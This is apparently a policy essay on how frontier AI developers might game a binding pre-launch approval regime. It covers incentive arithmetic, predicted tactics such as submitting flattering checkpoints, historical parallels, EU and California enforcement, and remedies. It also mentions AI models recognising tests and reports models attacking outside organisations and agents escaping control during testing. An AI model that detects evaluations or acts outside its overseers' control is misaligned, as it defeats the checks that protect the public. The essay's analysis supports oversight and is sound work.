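Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue expects a new model to add 10 per cent, or $5 billion a year. If it discloses an unfavourable test result, the regulator will want a repeat test that delays the launch by four weeks. The developer's older models will keep selling, so it will lose only the revenue the new model would have added in that time, about $384 million ($5 billion times 28/365). The developer could avoid that loss by withholding the result.

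| Penalty if caught after launch | Cost | Expected cost at a 10% chance of detection | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $450 million | $900 million |
| Four-week suspension of the model | $384 million | $38 million | $115 million | $230 million |

The $1 million fine, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, equals about ten minutes of this company's revenue. It would not deter a purely calculating developer even if detection were certain. The 3 per cent fine would deter it once the chance of detection passed about 26 per cent. A four-week suspension only cancels what the shortcut saved, so it would have to last much longer to deter a developer that expected not to be caught.

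If the regulator found the missing result before launch, the developer would pay the fine and also lose the four weeks it had hoped to save, so a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But longer delays make it more tempting to leave a result out. If the honest answer would have led to a three-month refusal, the delay would cost $1.25 billion, and the 3 per cent fine would deter the developer only if the chance of detection after launch was above 83 per cent.

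These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the new model would add only 2 per cent to revenue, a four-week delay would cost $77 million, and a 5 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. The example counts revenue rather than profit and assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. It also leaves out criminal charges, lost trust and the consciences of the staff, which would keep many companies honest even if detection were much less likely. However, a rival might use the four weeks to win customers permanently, which would increase the incentive to cheat.

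### What the earlier departures would become

The percentages below are rough judgements of the chance that at least one leading developer would behave in a given way during the first three years of binding approval. They are high partly because a single developer behaving that way is enough to count.

Developers that now publish their system cards late would probably press for fast reviews instead (95 per cent). A developer that needs approval before launch can't publish its evidence afterwards, but it can submit the evidence late and ask for an answer within days. Outside testers are already used to short deadlines. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Some well-organised developers might submit their evidence early, because a predictable timetable is worth more to them than a rushed one. Slow reviews can also be the regulator's fault. Even so, at least some companies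 would probably push for a faster review if a rival's model had just been approved.

A developer could call a new model a variant of one the regulator had already accepted (85 per cent), instead of releasing it without a card. OpenAI has used this argument for its Pro versions. Any workable regime would need a quick route for small updates, and the quicker it was, the more updates companies would describe as small. Marketing would discourage this, since a company that advertises a major advance will find it awkward to tell the regulator that little has changed.

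The tested model and the released one would probably still differ in at least one application for approval (80 per cent), as they did with o1. A company would be much less likely to submit a checkpoint because it looked safer than the others (20 per cent). Someone would have to compare the candidates and hide the reason for the choice, and the regulator could repeat the tests on the released version.

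Choosing which checkpoint to submit for approval may not seem dishonest, even to the people making the choice. Suppose five checkpoints are equally capable, and each would solve half of all hacking tasks in the long run. On a test of 50 tasks, luck would typically move each score by about 7 percentage points, and the lowest of the five scores would average about 42 per cent. A team could submit the lowest-scoring checkpoint, call it the most stable, and get under a 45 per cent threshold without having made anything safer.

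Developers could no longer rewrite the thresholds themselves, so they would almost certainly lobby the people who could. They have already started. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that OpenAI did not want the centre to be able to "approve or block deployments". Lobbying is not gaming in itself. A developer may be right that a test is out of date, or may lobby for stricter oversight, as Anthropic has in arguing that governments should have the power to block releases. It is less likely, at perhaps 75 per cent, that a company would seek a looser standard while its own model was under review.

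Disputes over ambiguous triggers, like those over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, would continue (90 per cent). A wrong reading would delay a developer by months, so a careful one would have good reason to ask the regulator in advance. That should settle many of the low-stakes questions. A company might still avoid asking whether a rule blocks its largest training run, because the regulator could say yes.

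Vague claims like those in the Grok 4 card would not satisfy a competent reviewer. A developer might instead submit a very long file in which the weak points are hard to find (70 per cent). The regulator could send back a file it couldn't follow, but if it were short of staff and under pressure to decide, it might not want to admit that it hadn't understood the file.

Developers seem unlikely to invent test results (a 5 to 10 per cent chance). None of the eight cases involved proven fabrication, and it is one of the few kinds of gaming that binding approval would make much riskier for developers.

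### Three approval regimes that failed

Volkswagen needed American regulators to approve its diesel cars, and for about seven years it deceived them. Its software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

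Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, about 15 per cent of its 2014 revenue.

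The Volkswagen case is the best reason to put the chance of a deliberately flattering submission at 20 per cent or more. A firm standard and the threat of heavy penalties did not prevent one, probably because the people involved did not expect anyone to test the cars on the road. The case also supports giving regulators the power to refuse approval, which got an answer out of Volkswagen after a year of questions had failed to.

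The comparison with Volkswagen fails in two ways. First, anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's emissions, but nobody can safely measure whether a model would help someone carry out a real biological attack. Second, Volkswagen's engineers had to write the deceptive software, while an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a regulator could get misleading results from an honest developer.

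Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to the dispute over variants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in 2017 as a changed version of an aircraft it had first certified in the 1960s. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made it more powerful during development. The FAA group that decided on pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, and many pilots did not know the software existed. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. A jury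 acquitted one of the two in 2022.

Boeing had a strong reason to make the change look small, as an AI developer would if a variant could avoid a full review. Boeing's own employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, which is a reason not to let developers test their own models on a regulator's behalf. But AI developers release major variants every few months rather than every few years, as aircraft makers do, so an AI regulator would have to decide whether a variant needs a full review far more often and in less time. It might also never learn that it had decided wrongly, because a crash leaves wreckage to examine, while someone who used a model to plan an attack may leave no trace of having used it.

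The third case concerns the paperwork for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly.

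Haddon-Cave thought the main cause was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. People treated the safety case as a document to complete rather than a way to find out what might go wrong. The same could happen with the twentieth application to approve an AI model if the first nineteen models had caused no disaster.

However, the Nimrod was already in service, so no launch depended on its safety case. That makes the case better evidence of complacency than of gaming under commercial pressure. The ministry was also BAE's customer, so it was less independent than an outside regulator should be.

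All three cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so they show that approval regimes can fail in the predicted ways, but not how often. The same regimes also approved many safe cars and aircraft, and commercial flying became much safer under binding certification.

### The European Union's rules

The closest AI rules to binding approval are in the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code's terms would have covered several of the earlier disputes.

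| Earlier dispute | What a company that signs the Code must do | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google's late card | Give the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market | With an interim report, the full one can be up to 15 business days late |
| OpenAI's Pro versions | Finish a new assessment before selling a change, such as extra computation, that undermines the old one | The company judges first whether the change is material |
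| o1's older checkpoint | Do the same after further training | As above |
| Rules revised just before a launch | Log how and why it changed its framework | No waiting period for changes to an existing framework |
| Google's silence about outside testers | Provide their available reports, or justify having used none | The public may see only a summary |

The AI Office can allow a late report only if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. One way to satisfy the Code is to put an executive who is not responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. This addresses the conflict of interest behind many of the generous readings from 2024 to 2026.

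None of this is binding approval. A company has to submit its report by launch, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept the report before launching. It can also decline to sign the Code and show another way that it complies with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could demand information, get access to models and order recalls. These powers let it act against a model after launch. A fine can reach 3 per cent of yearly sales, as in the incentive example.

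The AI Office received voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models attacked outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

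*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. People are already disputing an ambiguous trigger for the Act, though neither company has publicly made the lawyers' argument.

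### California's inquiry and Washington's requests

California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

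In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has ruled on these claims.

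Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, it shows how enforcement differs from approval. A company under investigation can keep selling its models while it argues about documents, but one that needs approval has to produce the documents before it can start selling them.

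Private groups are also trying to use the courts. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, seek court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. A judge without a specialised regulator's staff or technical standards could then decide what a developer must do before it continues.

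The federal government has come closer to approving individual releases, but informally. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal power to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Informal approval gives developers strong reason to cultivate good relations with officials, and outsiders have no written standard for judging the result.

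### Remedies and their costs

A regulator could answer each predicted behaviour, though every remedy has a price.

| Predicted behaviour | Remedy | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for a fast review | Start the clock only when the file is complete, and guarantee testers a minimum period | Safe models wait too | Politicians can still press for a quick decision |
| Calling a new model a variant | Run a short set of tests on every update, and require a full review if scores rise by a set amount | Testing many harmless updates | The short tests may miss a new ability |
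| Submitting a favourable checkpoint | Fingerprint the tested version and check it against the released one | Secure access to the developer's systems | Tools and filters can change while the weights stay the same |
| Lobbying over the standard | Freeze the standard for applications already under review | Some tests will be out of date | Lobbying moves to the next revision |
| Arguing over ambiguous triggers | Publish advance rulings, and require safeguards while doubt remains | Some unnecessary safeguards | Developers may avoid asking |
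| Burying weak evidence in a long file | Limit the length of the main argument, and have the regulator choose some tests | Expert staff and computing time | Models may recognise the tests |

A fingerprint is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the code, so a match shows that the developer is running the model the regulator tested. The regulator would have to check this on the developer's computers, because customers see only the model's answers. The regulator should also fingerprint the system prompt, the filters and the settings for extra computation. Otherwise, a model could pass the check despite late changes to its safeguards, like GPT-5.5's, or extra computation, as in OpenAI's Pro versions.

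The freeze should apply only to changes that make approval easier. If researchers discovered a new danger during a review, the regulator would need to be able to add a test. Developers could fairly complain that this made the timetable unpredictable, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for adding one.

Tests chosen by the regulator are the best answer to a selective application, because the developer can't prepare the model for questions it hasn't seen, but running them takes skilled people. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU's Code. They said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under its rules, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

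If ten companies each submitted four models a year, 100 people could spend an average of two and a half person-years on each model. That is more than seven times the four person-months that outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case for a single risk. That much time might be enough, but only if the staff did nothing else and the EU could hire them despite competition from the companies they would review.

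Licensed private auditors could share the work. A draft bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers to hire auditors who judge both whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether it follows its own framework. Transformer reported in June that the draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. However, a developer could hire the most lenient auditor. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, though it would sometimes send one who knows little about the model.

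Random checks would make large fines more effective. In the incentive example, a 3 per cent fine deterred the developer once the chance of detection passed 26 per cent. A regulator that thoroughly investigated one in three applications and found every missing result in them would exceed that level. In practice it would miss some, so it would have to check more often or impose larger penalties.

A protected channel for whistleblowers would cost much less, and the Code's drafters recommended that the AI Office set one up. It would work best when a developer hid a test result, because several employees would know about it. It would do little when the whole company was willing to defend a generous reading of the rules in public.
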